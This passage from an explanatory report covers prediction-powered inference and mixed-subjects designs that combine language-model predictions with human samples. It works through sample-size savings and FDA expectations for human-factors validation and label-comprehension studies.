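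The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the model responds to the treatment as people do. Otherwise, more responses only make a wrong result look more certain. In a large replication by Cui and colleagues, discussed by Hullman and colleagues, model responses produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model can also get most individual answers right and still lead researchers to wrong conclusions. In an example by Egami and colleagues, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but when the researchers used its labels as if they were real data, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

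Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the predictions without trusting them. The researchers need a large group of people for whom they have only predictions, and a smaller sample for whom they have both a prediction and the real outcome. The smaller sample shows how wrong the predictions are, and the researchers correct for that:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(large group) + (1/n) × Σ [Y − f](tested sample)

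Here f is the prediction for each person, Y is what the person did, N is the size of the large group, and n is the size of the tested sample. Σ means the sum over everyone in the group.

As an invented example, suppose a company has profiles of 10,000 customers and tests 400 others drawn from the same population. The model predicts that 48% of the 10,000 would accept the wrong answer. It predicts 45% for the 400, but only 30% of them do. The model's prediction for the 400 is 15 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 48 − 15, or 33%. This is above the 30% in the human sample because the predictions suggest that the 400 were slightly more careful than average.

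A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much notice to take of the model:

estimate = human average + λ × (average prediction in the large group − average prediction in the tested sample)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 gives the human average. The researchers choose the weight that gives the most precise estimate, so useless predictions get a weight near zero and don't make the estimate less precise, apart from adding a little noise in small samples. With a weight of 0.4, the company's estimate would be 31.2%.

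### The limit on what PPI can save

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how many people this saves. When predictions are plentiful:

human sample needed with PPI ÷ human sample needed without it ≈ 1 − ρ²

The symbol ρ is the correlation between the predictions and what individual people do. Applied to the test that needed 855 people per group, the formula gives:

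| Correlation with individual outcomes | Human sample saved | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 778 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 641 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 436 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 162 |

Because the formula squares the correlation, a mediocre model saves very little. Chen and colleagues show that when estimating an average from a large sample, no unbiased method can save more using the same predictions, so a more sophisticated method won't help much.

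A yes-or-no prediction has to be very accurate to reach the lower rows of the table. Suppose that 30% of people accept the wrong answer. If a model correctly identifies 70% of those who accept it and 70% of those who don't, its predictions have a correlation of only 0.37 with what people do, which reduces the required sample by 14%. If both figures were 90%, the reduction would be 60%.

The correlation also has to hold among people who see the same design. Suppose a model predicts exactly what share of users will accept the wrong answer on each page, but gives every user of a page the same prediction. It would be very useful for choosing between designs, but it wouldn't reduce the number of participants needed with PPI, because its predictions don't show which users of a page are more likely to make the mistake. Simulated users tend to be too alike, so they may have this problem. A team therefore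 needs to check a model separately for screening designs and for PPI.

For model judges, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which is a correlation of about 0.63. At that level, the human sample is as informative as one roughly 1.5 times its size.

### Mixed-subjects experiments

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) adapts PPI for experiments that combine responses from people with predictions from a language model. It treats the predictions as "potentially informative observations" and uses the human responses to correct them. The method gives an effective sample size, the number of people needed for an equally precise estimate without predictions. It also helps researchers divide a budget between human responses and model predictions, which are cheaper but less informative.

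Real gains have been small so far. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size by about 13% at most, to 11,275. By the formula that Chen and colleagues use, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35. A second group applied PPI to two large social surveys, with 100 human responses as the standard, and gained up to 14%. Better models may improve on this, but people often answer the same question differently on different days, and no model can predict that variation.

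Van Loon and Kanopka's software shows how a team would run such an experiment. The team starts with a pilot of perhaps 100 people and 200 prediction-only cases, and has the model predict what each person would do with the plain page and with the new one. The team then measures how closely the predictions match the pilot results, and the software suggests how many people and predictions to pay for in the main study. The team must use the same model and prompt for the people tested and the prediction-only cases, and both must come from the same population, so invented personas wouldn't qualify.

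In van Loon and Kanopka's worked example, predictions cost one cent each and the budget is $5,000. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 predictions, which would be about as precise as 1,900 people alone. However, the data are artificial, with correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 built in. With a correlation of 0.35, spending $4,750 on 950 people and $250 on 25,000 predictions would be about as precise as 1,080 people alone. The same budget would pay for 1,000 people without predictions, so the gain is about 8%. A team would have to decide whether that justifies the extra work.

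### Where regulators expect tests on people

Medical device makers have dealt with dangerous interfaces for much longer than AI companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises them to do human factors validation, a test near the end of development in which intended users operate the finished interface. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) focuses on critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all.

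The guidance lets manufacturers use cheaper methods before the final test: expert reviews and checklists to identify the critical tasks, and small trials to improve the design. The final test still involves people, partly because many of the errors are impossible to predict without watching someone use the device. By the same reasoning, an AI reviewer could do some of the early work but would not replace the final test.

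The 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients would need at least 30. This is far below 855 because the test is meant to find problems and fix them, so researchers watch each participant closely and ask about every mistake. If a problem affects 10% of users, the chance that at least one of 15 people will run into it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. But 15 people can't show that a problem is rare, because even if all of them succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 18%.

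The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports no fundamental change in the agency's expectations for validation tests. A separate document from May 2026 covers which results companies should submit. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains that companies may not always need to submit new test data for a device with critical tasks. The decision also depends on how complex the interface is, how well the existing safeguards work and whether people have safely used a similar interface in the past. The same questions could reasonably apply to a company that wants to skip a human test of a familiar warning.

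Drug labels are an even closer parallel to a chatbot's warnings, because they too are text that people may misread or ignore. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) notes that the agency sometimes requires companies to test whether consumers understand a proposed label. Participants typically read the label and answer questions about made-up situations, such as whether a person with a certain illness should take the drug. These studies estimate the percentage of people who understand the label, so they need more participants than a device test. More than 700 people helped test the label the FDA developed for nonprescription naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. If 90% of 700 people understand an instruction, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

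Some of these programmes also use small studies to prepare for large ones. The *OMB approval memo* for an FDA label project describes individual interviews with adolescents, which the researchers used to check the pilot questions and decide how many people the main study needed.

The FDA treats understanding a label and acting on it as separate matters. In a self-selection study, people decide whether a drug is suitable for them. According to a summary by RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, the agency advises using a label as close as possible to the final one, avoiding leading questions and including people with low literacy. Where necessary, the study should also recruit extra people who have a medical reason not to take the drug. For the painkiller page, those would be people on blood thinners.
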